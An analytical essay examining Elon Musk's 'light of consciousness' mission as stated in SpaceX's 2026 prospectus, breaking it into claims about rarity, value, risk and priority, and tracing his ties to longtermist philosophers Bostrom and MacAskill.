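# "Extending the Light of Consciousness": Elon Musk's Case for Space, Its Links to Longtermism, and What It Means for AI

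## The claim and the ideas it rests on

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, first offered its shares to the public in 2026. The prospectus that US law required it to file for investors includes a statement of purpose near the front. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, commits SpaceX to building the technology needed to settle life on more than one planet, to find out what the universe is really like, and to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Fortune (2026) had already quoted the same mission from the first public version of 20 May.

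The phrase "light of consciousness" is Musk's own, and he used it long before the filing. He uses it to mean the existence of conscious experience, which he pictures as a candle in a dark universe. The mission statement rests on the idea that conscious experience may exist only on Earth and could end, so people should carry it to other planets and eventually to other stars. SpaceX has owned xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, since February 2026, so the statement now covers the purpose of an AI developer as well as a rocket maker.

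SpaceX gives its reasons in a passage of its prospectus headed "Why This Matters Now". The company argues that human civilisation is exposed to threats nobody can predict or control because it has only ever lived on one celestial body. Settling elsewhere, it says, would provide "species-level redundancy" and spare humans the fate of the dinosaurs. A few paragraphs later, it looks forward to a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" and an unprecedented economic boom. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so it is good evidence of what the company chose to tell investors but much weaker evidence of what motivates its founder.

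In the same passage SpaceX writes of reaching "beyond Earth's cradle", an image more than a century old. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight, wrote in a letter usually dated to 1911 that a planet is the cradle of mind, but that one cannot live in a cradle for ever. Later writers often changed "mind" to "humanity", but the original word is closer to Musk's "consciousness". The American astronomer Carl Sagan argued in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that something eventually hits every planet, so any civilisation that lasts must learn to leave its own. He also cautioned that humans have nowhere else to settle in the near future and had better look after the Earth. The full title of *Elon Musk*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, includes the name of Sagan's book.

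### The five claims

Musk tends to give the reasoning in a sentence or two. Written out, it needs five claims:

1. Consciousness is rare, and may exist only here.
2. Its existence has very great value.
3. It is in danger for as long as it lives on a single planet.
4. Spreading through space protects it or multiplies it.
5. This work therefore deserves priority over most other uses of money and talent.

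Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* that Musk told his audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 to assume that consciousness "is extremely rare and it might only be us", and concluded that "we need to do everything possible" to keep it from going out. In two sentences he went from the top of this list almost to the bottom, without stating the claims in between. Those claims may well be true, but each needs its own support, and the kind of support differs. Astronomy bears on claim 1 and ethics on claim 2. Claims 3 and 4 are about risk and engineering, while claim 5 is a comparison, which nobody can settle by looking at space alone.

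All five depend on what "consciousness" means. Here it means subjective experience. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, such as what it is like to taste salt or have a toothache. Intelligence is a different property, the ability to solve problems and reach goals. A newborn baby solves very few problems but almost certainly feels pain, while hardly anyone thinks a chess program that beats every human player feels anything.

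The survival of consciousness is also different from the survival of humans. If humans died out, experience would continue if other animals lived on or if machines that had experiences replaced humans. It would end if the machines had none and no animals survived. SpaceX conflates the two ideas when it promises redundancy for the species and safety for the light of consciousness in a single sentence. The difference is small for a rocket company planning to move people to Mars, but large for one that also builds AI.

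**Claim 1, rarity.** The usual starting point is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a universe so vast and old shows no sign of other civilisations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. According to Rogelberg, Musk wrote in 2023 that the scariest answer is that there are no aliens. He returned to the subject in December 2026 on Tablet magazine's podcast *God Coded*. In *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), the Russian newspaper Ведомости reports his joke that none of SpaceX's roughly 11,000 satellites has ever had to dodge an alien spacecraft. This is very weak evidence, since the satellites occupy only a shell of space just above the Earth. The paradox also concerns only civilisations that would leave visible traces, so the absence of such traces doesn't rule out planets full of creatures that feel but build nothing.

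Musk's views on consciousness fit poorly with this claim. *What if silicon is conscious?* (The News International, 2026) reports that he posted in November 2026 that consciousness is "either an illusion or ubiquitous on a gradient". In the 2019 interview, which *Elon Musk: Consciousness* transcribes, he had doubted that it permeates all matter and asked how anyone could tell. If consciousness is everywhere in some degree, it isn't rare, and claim 1 holds only in a narrower form, perhaps that rich or reflective consciousness is rare. If consciousness is an illusion, claim 2 is in doubt, because it is no longer clear what the valuable thing is. However, one post doesn't establish a settled philosophy, and Musk may not have had space settlement in mind when he wrote it.

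**Claim 2, value.** Most people accept that conscious lives can be worth living, but they disagree about whether it is a loss when such lives never begin. Total utilitarians hold that we should maximise the sum of well-being, including that of people who would exist only if we act. On their view, an empty planet that could have held happy people is a loss in the same way that a death is. On a person-affecting view, we owe concern mainly to people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Extinction is then a catastrophe for the people it kills, but nobody is wronged by never existing.

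Longtermism is the idea that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks people face today. Longtermists reason that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be enormously many of them, and that some choices made now will shape their prospects. Many arguments for longtermism are based on total utilitarianism, but people can also hold it for other reasons, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. Claim 2 as Musk states it does not commit him to any of these positions. A total utilitarian and a person-affecting theorist can both endorse "Do not let it go out", though for different reasons and with quite different degrees of urgency.

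**Claim 3, danger.** An existential risk is one that would end intelligent life originating on Earth, or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count, even if everyone survived it. SpaceX uses the term for the hazards of living on one planet, which fits some hazards well. A large asteroid, for example, would hit Earth but not Mars. However, an engineered disease could reach Mars aboard a ship, and a hostile AI could reach it by radio. Claim 3 is strong only to the extent that the worst dangers stay on the planet where they start.

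**Claim 4, spreading.** SpaceX describes the destination as "Kardashev Type II status". In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the energy they use: Type I uses the energy available on its planet, Type II the full output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. SpaceX's glossary defines only Type II. The scale measures only energy, so a civilisation of machines without consciousness could reach Type II. Moving up the scale therefore doesn't prove progress on the mission unless someone also shows that conscious beings are using the energy.

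**Claim 5, priority.** A person can accept the first four claims and still reject this one. Money for rockets competes with money for tracking asteroids, preventing pandemics or building shelters on Earth, each of which also lowers the chance that everyone dies, possibly at a far lower price. Musk's own ranking varies. Vedomosti reports that he called spreading consciousness beyond Earth one of humanity's main tasks, but his phrase "everything possible" at Davos leaves hardly any room for other tasks. Rogelberg cites a critic of this claim, Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian at the American Institute of Physics, who argues that such a survivalist outlook serves to justify "technological escalation at any cost". She objects to what people permit themselves once they believe that everything is at stake, which does not show that the stakes are small.

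### Three aims in one phrase

"Extending the light" can refer to at least three aims, and Musk has voiced all of them. According to *The Blueprint*, a personal website that collects his statements, he wrote in March 2021 that he was gathering resources to "extend" the light of consciousness, and that October that his money would go to "preserve" it. *The Blueprint* is a weak source for exact wording, but the two verbs describe different projects.

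The preservation aim is to keep consciousness from dying out. One secure population is enough to meet it, and a second home is valuable as insurance. Suppose, for illustration, that each settled planet has a 1% risk of losing all its inhabitants in a given century, and that the risks are independent. With one planet, the chance of losing everyone is 1%. With two it is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, and with three it is 0.0001%. The second planet removes 0.99 percentage points of risk, and the third removes a hundredth as much. Anyone whose aim is preservation should therefore care a great deal about the first self-sufficient settlement and little about the tenth. This calculation fails if the settlement needs supplies from Earth or if one disaster can reach both places, because the risks are then no longer independent.

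The expansion aim is to make as much consciousness as possible. On this view, more minds are always better, so a third planet is worth as much as the second if it holds as many worthwhile lives, and the work is never finished. This is the aim that fits total utilitarianism. Musk comes close to it in the *God Coded* interview. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the conversation, he described Tesla, SpaceX and his social network X as parts of one effort to maximise the light cone of human consciousness. In physics, a light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from a given point could reach.

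The understanding aim is to enlarge consciousness in order to learn what the universe is and which questions to ask about it. Musk traces this aim to a childhood crisis about the meaning of life. In the same interview, he recalled that it came when he was eleven or twelve, and that reading Schopenhauer and Nietzsche made it worse. Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* helped. In the novel, a supercomputer works out that the answer to everything is 42, but nobody knows what the question was. Musk concluded that framing a question well is the hard part, in engineering as in philosophy, and that a larger consciousness is more likely to do it. When asked what the question is, he admitted that he could not say. Under this aim, consciousness is valuable at least partly as a means, and whether more of it helps depends on who the additional minds are and what they do.

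The same project often serves all three aims, which is one reason the phrase works so well. The aims conflict when money is short. A funder might have to choose, for example, between a settlement of a few thousand people on Mars that could survive without shipments from Earth and a million satellites carrying computers for AI. SpaceX has ambitions of both kinds. Newswav's *Elon Musk's wants to send a million people to Mars* describes a pay condition for Musk that requires a permanent Martian colony of at least one million inhabitants. The US Federal Communications Commission approved a plan for a million such satellites on 25 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

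A funder who wants preservation should choose the settlement, even though it is small. The satellites would orbit Earth, serve customers there and depend on its factories for replacements, so they would not last long after a collapse on Earth.

Whether the satellites or the settlement would do more to expand consciousness depends on whether a mind that runs on computers could be conscious, which philosophers dispute. If it could, the satellites might one day hold far more experience than a few thousand settlers. Otherwise the satellites would hold none, and the settlement would do more. But a funder who only wanted more conscious lives would then do better to support them on Earth, where breathable air doesn't have to be supplied.

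Understanding is the hardest of the three to judge. AI running on the satellites might greatly speed up science without feeling anything, in which case intelligence would serve the purpose that Musk assigns to consciousness. He seems content to have both, since IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports that he favours the growth of biological and digital intelligence together.

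SpaceX would probably reject the choice. In its prospectus, the company presents a Moon base as both a way to expand AI computing and a stepping stone to a civilisation on Mars. For someone whose aim is preservation, that answer is good only if the Mars settlement is established before the disaster it is meant to insure against.

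## What Musk and SpaceX have said, 2012 to 2026

Musk voiced the three aims over time. One of his earliest well-known statements about consciousness is about understanding. In a June 2012 commencement address at the California Institute of Technology, he said he had once struggled to work out what it all meant. He had concluded that people should expand the "scope and scale" of consciousness so that they would be better able to ask the right questions.

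The phrase "light of consciousness" had appeared in print by the end of September 2014, when the magazine Aeon published "Exodus", a long interview by Ross Andersen. Musk may well have used it in talks before then. In the passage that Gizmodo reprinted, he told critics who would rather spend money on poverty and disease than on space that solving both would mean little if no humans were left. He also answered people who regard humans as a blight on the Earth, asserting "a duty to maintain the light of consciousness". This is the preservation aim, since "maintain" means only that the light should continue. Musk was also defending human beings, and he moved from humanity to civilisation to consciousness as if they were the same thing.

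Readers interpreted the interview differently. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk Wants to Colonize Mars*, presented the plan as a safe haven in case of catastrophe, with a hoped-for million people on Mars by the end of the century. The blog The Frailest Thing (2014) agreed that the survival of the species was the central theme, but described Musk as setting out to conquer space. Musk told Andersen that settlers would have to rebuild an entire industrial base on Mars, and that even a million people would have to be extraordinarily productive to do it. On that reasoning, the colony must be large to preserve the species, because a smaller one would die once the supply ships stopped, although a fgure of a million does sound more like conquest than insurance.

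Stranger's Guide quotes two reasons Musk gave in 2015 for settling Mars. One, which he called "defensive," was to ensure that the light of consciousness is not extinguished. The other was that it would be an amazing adventure, which most people would enjoy vicariously. This second reason falls under none of the three aims, since it concerns the excitement of people alive now and doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. SpaceX still appealed to this excitement in 2026, when it opened the summary of its prospectus with a quotation from Musk about waking up in the morning and thinking that the future is going to be great.

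In September 2016, Musk told the International Astronautical Congress in Guadalajara that his main reason for accumulating personal assets was to pay for the Mars project. Three years later, presenting a prototype of the Starship rocket in Texas, he called consciousness rare and precious and urged people to preserve its light. He argued for hurrying because life on Earth has only just gained the ability to leave, after four and a half billion years, and nobody knows how long the opportunity will last.

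Musk wrote his two best-known posts on the subject in 2021, both in response to complaints about his wealth. In March, after Senator Bernie Sanders had attacked the fortunes of Musk and Jeff Bezos, Musk wrote that he was "accumulating resources" to make life multiplanetary and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". In October, while Senate Democrats were proposing a tax on billionaires' unrealised gains, he wrote that he planned to use the money to get humanity to Mars and "preserve the light of consciousness". He changed "extend" to "preserve" within seven months, with no sign that he had changed his mind. He may have treated the words as interchangeable, so a single verb is weak evidence of which aim he had in mind.

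By 2023 he was also using the image of a candle, which he paired with the Fermi paradox. The image conveys rarity and fragility, and it suggests preservation, because people shield a candle from the wind and it gives light without growing.

### Davos, the xAI memo and the Moon

At Davos in January 2026, Musk gave all three aims in about half an hour. In Rev's transcript, *Musk Speaks at WEF*, he told Laurence Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, that his companies exist to make a great future for civilisation more likely and to "expand consciousness beyond earth". A minute later he justified this expansion as a way to preserve consciousness. He returned to his image of a candle that "could easily go out" and said SpaceX's purpose was to make sure that consciousness continues after a natural or man-made disaster on Earth.

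Musk turned to understanding near the end, when Fink asked what had inspired him. He described a "philosophy of curiosity". He wanted to know how the universe began, whether the standard model of physics is right about it, whether aliens exist, and which questions people don't yet know to ask. "And AI will help us with these things", he added. In the same conversation, he warned that people must be very careful with AI and robots to avoid the world of the *Terminator* films.

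On 2 February SpaceX bought xAI, and Musk explained the purchase in a memo. heise online's *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI* describes it as a letter to employees, though he also released it publicly. In the memo's central sentence, quoted by Fortune (2026), Musk called the merger the next book in the two companies' mission, which he described as "scaling to make a sentient sun" with the aims of understanding the universe and extending the light of consciousness to the stars. He did not mention survival in that sentence.

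"Sentient" normally means able to feel. If Musk meant it literally, he was proposing to build a conscious being on the scale of a star, and consciousness would spread through machines.

*xAI Blasts Off*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, says the phrase is presumably a fanciful description of highly advanced AI. That reading is plausible because Musk likes such flourishes, but it leaves open what "consciousness" means in the second half of the same sentence and whether such a machine could feel anything.

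In its application to launch a million AI satellites, SpaceX described them as a first step towards a Kardashev Type II civilisation, as Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* recalls. Within weeks, Musk announced that SpaceX had turned its attention from Mars to a "self-growing city on the Moon". He maintained that the mission was still to extend consciousness and life to the stars, but said the overriding priority was to secure the future of civilisation and the Moon was the faster way to do it. A lunar city is weaker insurance than a Martian one, because it is only three days' flight from Earth and a war could reach it more easily. Musk made a similar argument in 2018, when he said a base on Mars was more likely than one on the Moon to survive a world war.

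### The prospectus, read closely

SpaceX's one-sentence mission statement has three parts. Making life multiplanetary is the goal SpaceX says it was founded to pursue. Understanding "the true nature of the universe" is the goal xAI announced at its launch in July 2023. Extending the light of consciousness to the stars repeats Musk's March 2021 post word for word. SpaceX may therefore have added the goal of understanding the universe because it had just bought xAI, without any change in Musk's thinking.

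The securities filing also reuses wording from the February memo. Both describe the merged company as the most ambitious, vertically integrated innovation engine "on (and off) Earth". But the mission statement no longer mentions a sentient sun. SpaceX instead promises to "harness the Sun to power a truth-seeking artificial intelligence". The new wording, which treats the Sun as a source of electricity, is much easier to defend to a securities regulator.

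News Controller's *SpaceX's investor pitch reads like a sci-fi manifesto* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider article, counts ten uses of "light of consciousness" in the 277 pages of the original filing. In the amended version of 1 June, at least six uses occur in the summary and the opening pages on the business. Four of those repeat the mission statement, and the other two are a single sentence printed twice, in which SpaceX promises that the light "will not be tied to a single planet". The repetition shows that SpaceX made the phrase its official wording, but the ten uses are not ten separate arguments. The article also calls the phrase a lofty way of saying "human intelligence", which confuses intelligence with consciousness.

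SpaceX makes the argument in "Why This Matters Now", which appears in a short form in the summary and a longer form later. The longer version lists asteroid impacts, volcanic activity, solar fluctuations and man-made global conflicts as threats. It omits AI and engineered diseases, two of the dangers that writers on existential risk discuss most. SpaceX then says that extinction-level events have a "non-zero probability" over periods measured in millions of years, and that relying on one planet "carries existential risk with a probability of one".

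Both statements can be true, but they describe different lengths of time. Suppose a natural disaster capable of killing everyone strikes on average once in 100 million years. The chance of at least one in *t* years is then 1 − e^(−t/100,000,000). Over a billion years, that is more than 99.99%, which is close enough to "a probability of one". Over the next century, it is about one in a million. So even if everything said about asteroids and volcanoes is true, it is a reason to leave Earth eventually but almost no reason to start this decade. The risk from war might be high within a lifetime, but SpaceX gives no estimate for it.

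AI is the main reason for the "now" in the heading. SpaceX writes that the AI era "intensifies the urgency of our mission" because AI could speed up space exploration and needs more electricity than Earth can easily supply. The company compares annual growth of less than 3% in American power generation with faster growth in China, and says that a solar panel in orbit can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as one on the ground. This argument for putting data centres in orbit does not depend on consciousness being rare in the galaxy.

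Near the start of the summary, SpaceX says that AI "accelerates" its mission and repeats the mission's three parts. In the longer version of "Why This Matters Now", it explains that AI will be humanity's "greatest tool for innovation and navigation" and will help people master the complexity of founding new civilisations. AI serves the mission as a tool here, and nothing in the passage requires it to be conscious. The danger SpaceX raises in the passage is that AI might exhaust resources on Earth and cause instability. It does not mention loss of human control over AI there, which is the danger behind Musk's *Terminator* remark at Davos.

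Its closing sentences put the "perpetually expanding" civilisation and the economic boom first, and SpaceX then adds that it would be "also contributing to the safeguards of humanity's future against existential risk". This wording presents survival, which was the duty in 2014, as a further benefit of growth. But the next part of the prospectus gives the company's "ultimate goal" as a self-sustaining human presence on other planets, and preservation depends on that presence being self-sufficient.

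In its warnings to investors, under "Our Challenges", SpaceX says that pursuing the mission "drives our decision-making" and is the foundation of its business plan. It also says that some of the industries it counts on, including passenger travel to Mars, do not exist today. In its summary of risk factors, it adds that plans to carry people to the Moon and Mars may never be commercially viable. American securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, so even a company that believed in its mission would have to print much the same warnings. Jalopnik therefore goes too far in treating them as proof that SpaceX doesn't believe its own story.

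### Scope, scale and Douglas Adams

Musk's reason for wanting more consciousness, and not only to preserve what exists, has changed little since the Caltech address. Ashlee Vance's biography *Elon Musk* (2015) records the same reasoning, which Musk traced to Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In 2018, SpaceX launched Musk's Tesla car into orbit around the Sun with the book's motto, "Don't Panic", on the dashboard screen. CBS News' *Extended transcript* of Musk's conversation with Jeffrey Kluger of Time magazine also lists inspiration from Adams among its main subjects.

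He doesn't define "scope" or "scale". A natural reading is that scale means how much consciousness there is, such as the number of minds, while scope means how much those minds can take in. Putting a billion more people on Mars would increase the scale. A new sense, a better telescope or a better theory would increase the scope. The argument then runs as follows:

1. We don't know the meaning of life or the nature of the universe.
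2. We cannot find the answers until we know which questions to ask.
3. More minds, and minds that take in more, are likelier to find those questions.
4. So we should increase the scope and scale of consciousness.
5. Extinction would end the search, so we must also keep consciousness going.

In this form, understanding is the purpose, and expansion and preservation are means to it. That would explain why Musk switches between the verbs so easily. Adams's plot supports the fifth step surprisingly well, because it is about a search that fails by depending on one planet. After the supercomputer produces the answer 42, it designs a bigger computer, the Earth, to find the question. The Earth's living inhabitants are part of the machinery. Aliens demolish the planet to make way for a bypass, five minutes before the computation finishes.

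But Adams was joking. A later book gives a version of the question, "What do you get if you multiply six by nine?", which doesn't match the answer. A reader could as easily conclude that the search for an ultimate question is absurd.

The third step is the weakest. More people can produce more ideas, but only if they have food, education and the freedom to think, and billions of people on Earth lack at least one of these. Improving schools might be a faster way to get better questions. Musk also said at Davos that AI will help find the questions, which again raises the problem that an AI that feels nothing might be the one to ask them.

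### What changed in 2026

The table sorts the main statements by aim. The labels are judgements, and "extend" in particular could mean making the light last longer as well as carrying it further.

| Date | Occasion | Wording or idea | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Caltech address | expand "scope and scale" | understanding |
| September 2014 | Aeon interview | "duty to maintain" | preservation |
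| 2015 | Remarks on Mars | "defensive reason"; adventure | preservation |
| September 2019 | Starship presentation | preserve the light | preservation |
| March 2021 | Post on his wealth | "extend… to the stars" | expansion |
| October 2021 | Post on his wealth | "preserve" | preservation |
| 2023 | Remarks on the Fermi paradox | tiny candle | preservation |
| January 2026 | Davos | "expand"; candle; curiosity | all three |
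| February 2026 | xAI memo | "sentient sun"; understand; extend | understanding, expansion |
| February 2026 | Post on the Moon city | extend; secure civilisation | expansion, preservation |
| May–June 2026 | Prospectus | three-part mission | all three |

Five of the seven statements from before 2026 are about preservation. Expansion appears in all four statements from 2026, and understanding in three. This fits the view that Musk began with survival and later added growth and knowledge. But these are prominent statements, not a random sample, and there are exceptions. He stated the aim of understanding in 2012, before any of the others in the table, and wrote the expansionist slogan in 2021. Preservation still appears in three of the four statements from 2026.

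The emphasis therefore shifted, but the ideas were already there. SpaceX's adoption of the whole set as its corporate mission is clearly new, and so is AI's role in the 2026 mission, which is to help people get to Mars. Musk had earlier connected AI with Mars as a threat, describing Mars in a 2017 Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd as a bolt-hole in case AI turned on humanity.

### Audiences and motives

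Musk was using the phrase nine years before he founded xAI and twelve years before SpaceX sold shares to the public, so he can't have invented it to promote either. He has also repeated it for so long that he is unlikely to have taken up the idea on a whim. It is harder to tell whether the idea moves him to act, because he had something to gain nearly every time he said it. In 2021 he was defending his fortune against critics and a proposed tax. In February 2026 he was addressing the staff of two companies he had just combined, some of whom he would want to keep and inspire. By June SpaceX was seeking money from the public, including small investors in Europe. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) covers up to 55,555,555 shares at no more than $162 each, or up to about $9 billion in total.

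A statement is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere person is more likely to make it than an insincere one. A founder who feared for the light of consciousness would tell investors so, but one who only wanted their money might say the same thing if he thought it would work. A statement that could harm the speaker's interests is better evidence, and the mission may have hurt SpaceX a little with investors. City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who fears that the company may squander Starlink's profits on sending people to Mars instead of paying shareholders. Such concerns would have given a founder who cared only about the share price some reason to play Mars down.

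But the mission also attracts investors. News Controller quotes the venture capitalist Kevin Kwok calling the filing the "most enjoyable S1 read in a long time". A company that warns investors that its mission drives its decisions is also in a better position if they later complain about its spending on Mars.

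## Musk's endorsements of longtermist writing

Between 2014 and 2022, Musk recommended three works by Oxford philosophers. He had little to gain from investors by doing so, which makes the recommendations a fairer guide to his beliefs than a prospectus, although a ten-word post commits him to very little. Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote two of the works. The third is by William MacAskill, who helped start effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Bostrom's early papers supplied many of the arguments that longtermists now use, and MacAskill's book is the best-known popular defence of longtermism.

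### The three posts

In August 2014 Musk wrote "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom". He added that people need to be "super careful" with AI, which he called "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor quoted the whole post in *Elon Musk*. Bostrom's book is about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than humans, and Musk seems to have taken its warning seriously. At about the same time he said he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", a remark the Kottke blog quoted in a post titled *Superintelligence*.

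This is the most straightforward of the three endorsements, because Musk named the book and drew a lesson from it in his own words. But the lesson is about AI, and someone who cared only about people alive today could recommend the book for the same reason.

His endorsement of Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" is harder to interpret. On 24 May 2022, Musk reposted a link to this 2003 paper, which estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. Many accounts credit him with calling it "Likely the most important paper ever written". Deccan Herald reported in a 2025 profile that he reposted the link "with this line". Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022) attributes the words to "the original tweet", which Musk shared, and doesn't name who wrote it.

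Salon is the more reliable source. It published its article within two months of the repost, and its writer carefully distinguished the original post from Musk's sharing of it. A reporter writing three years later could easily have merged the two. Somebody else probably wrote the praise, and Musk reposted it. Salon's writer, a former longtermist who is now a fierce critic, concedes that a repost isn't always an endorsement but thinks this one was, because Musk already admired Bostrom's work. It is reasonable to conclude that Musk liked the paper, but not that he ranks it above every other paper.

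Musk (2022) gave the third endorsement in his own words on 2 August 2022: "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." He was quoting an April post in which MacAskill announced *What We Owe the Future* and defined longtermism as the view that the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy* reported the same wording that day. The book came out about two weeks later, so Musk had either seen an advance copy or was relying on MacAskill's summary.

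Writers have since disagreed about what Musk meant by "this". The New Statesman (2022) took it to mean the book. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022) took it to mean longtermism, and misquoted Musk as saying "my own philosophy". The Conversation wrote that Musk had claimed a close match with "MacAskill's effective altruism". The first two readings are fair, since MacAskill's post gave both the book's title and the definition of longtermism. The third is hard to support, because neither his post nor Musk's mentions effective altruism.

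The definition is also modest. In a 2021 paper, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had defended the stronger view that the far future is *the* key moral priority. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* points out that MacAskill moved this distinction to an appendix of the book and called the long-run future "a" priority in the main text. Millions of people who have never heard of longtermism would probably accept the modest version, so Musk's post doesn't show that he would sacrifice much today for distant generations.

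### Money and messages

In 2015 Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The institute chose the recipients and announced 37 grants that July, mostly to university researchers. Deccan Herald reports that some of the money helped fund Bostrom's institute at Oxford, which has since closed. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book about a year before the grants. In August 2015, Musk also joined Bostrom on a panel about AI at an effective altruism conference.

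A $10 million donation is better evidence of concern than a post, though it was a small part of what Musk could give. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on him, *Elon Musk*, also lists $100 million that he committed in 2021 to a prize for removing carbon from the air. It quotes his plan to spend about half his money on problems on Earth and half on a self-sustaining Martian city, to ensure the continuation of life "of all species". That phrase includes more than humans and other conscious beings, since most species are plants, fungi or microbes.

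On 29 March 2022, a few months before the endorsements, MacAskill messaged Musk about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Musk had by then polled his followers about free speech on Twitter. Bankman-Fried had promised to give away nearly all his fortune, and MacAskill advised his charitable fund. Forkast quotes the message, in which MacAskill called Bankman-Fried "my collaborator", said he might want to buy Twitter and make it "better for the world", and suggested "a possible joint effort".

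When Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money", MacAskill put his fortune at $24 billion. According to Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022), MacAskill added that $1 billion to $3 billion "would be easy" and that Bankman-Fried could manage up to $8 billion without outside financing. Musk asked MacAskill to vouch for Bankman-Fried, and he did so warmly, citing Bankman-Fried's dedication to humanity's long-term future. Musk still seemed hesitant, as Fortune (2022) noted when a court filing made the messages public that September. Axios reports that Musk and Bankman-Fried eventually spoke by phone, after which Bankman-Fried told Musk he was no longer interested. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

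MacAskill evidently expected concern for the long term to count in a prospective partner's favour, but Musk first asked about money. Given these messages, Musk's endorsement in August may simply have been a favour to someone he had been in touch with. In a television interview, included in the research organisation Forethought's collection of his public remarks about Bankman-Fried, MacAskill said that "a decent chunk of my life is talking to billionaires". He was trying to persuade them to give away almost all their money, and thought the standard should be 99% or more. Musk instead plans to put half of his fortune towards a city on Mars.

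### How well the philosophies match

MacAskill wants people to settle space eventually. Brad Tabas, a critic of the idea, quotes a passage on this from *What We Owe the Future* in *[To] the last [be] human*. MacAskill argues that civilisation could last hundreds of millions of years on Earth, but trillions if it spread across many solar systems. It could also be far larger, since the Milky Way has around a hundred billion stars. He concludes that making this future happen would be enormously important if the society people build is a flourishing one, and he calls this a "moral case for space settlement". It closely resembles Musk's aim of expansion, except that MacAskill requires the society to be a good one.

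Musk and MacAskill disagree about when people should go to space. The Institute for the Future, in a review of *What We Owe the Future*, reports that MacAskill makes a moral case for going but doesn't think people should pursue it now. His caution stems largely from what he calls lock-in, the danger that whoever holds power at a decisive moment could entrench their values for a very long time. In an interview that Forethought reproduces, he named "first space exploration" as one such moment, along with the development of human-level AI and the formation of a world government. He also compares the galaxy to an archipelago in the book, because people who had spread to the stars would once again live far apart. If they carried bad values with them, nobody on Earth could easily correct them.

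MacAskill's later essay *How to make the future better* goes further. It gives two reasons why humanity might want to delay the widespread settlement of space or the extraction of its resources:

1. A single country or company could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system, such as a billion times more solar energy than reaches the Earth. It could then turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent dominance, without fighting anyone.
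2. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so the way people first divide them up could shape the future for a very long time.

Musk argues for haste because the opportunity to leave Earth may not last. The delay MacAskill considers would especially restrain companies like SpaceX, so the two men seriously disagree, even if both hope people will one day live around other stars.

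Musk and MacAskill also differ about what is likely to destroy civilisation. MacAskill thinks that most knowledge would survive even if 99% of people died, and that the survivors could probably rebuild. The New Republic, which finds this complacent, quotes his view that the cooling after a nuclear war would be "bad but manageable" in coastal South America and Australia. If he is right, civilisation on Earth could recover from many of the disasters that worry Musk, and a backup on Mars would be less useful. MacAskill sees AI and engineered diseases as greater threats to human survival, and both could also reach a settlement on Mars. The two men are closer on birth rates. MacAskill encourages his readers to have children and fears that technological progress might stall, while Musk posted in 2022 that population collapse was a bigger risk to civilisation than global warming.

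Neither philosopher claims Musk as a follower. Bostrom told Deccan Herald by email that Musk struck him as "inclined to do his own thinking". MacAskill's reply was more critical. By then Musk had led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort and boasted of feeding the aid agency USAID "into the wood chipper". MacAskill wrote that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures", and that protecting the future requires international cooperation and the institutions that make it possible. Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired effective altruism, doubted that anyone "altruistic at all" would have overlooked what the cuts would do to hundreds of millions of people.

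Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, was kinder, saying that Musk "makes money now and spends it on making the long-term future good". Tegmark is well informed, having known Musk for a decade, but his institute also received Musk's $10 million.

The Conversation compared Musk's conduct with the ideals of effective altruism and called his record "choppy". Its main example is from 2021, when the head of the United Nations World Food Program asked him and Jeff Bezos for $6 billion. Musk promised to pay if the UN could prove that the money would end world hunger. The agency sent him a plan and said the money would not end world hunger but would save an estimated 42 million people from starvation. That comes to about $143 a person. The public record suggests that Musk never gave the agency the money, although he soon gave a similar sum to his own foundation.

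The article also notes that better public transport and safety laws could save lives on the road without anyone having to buy a Tesla. It presents SpaceX as the best evidence that Musk is a longtermist, but adds that some longtermists fear a corporate space race. One critic it cites, the political scientist Daniel Deudney, has warned that such a race could end in interplanetary totalitarianism.

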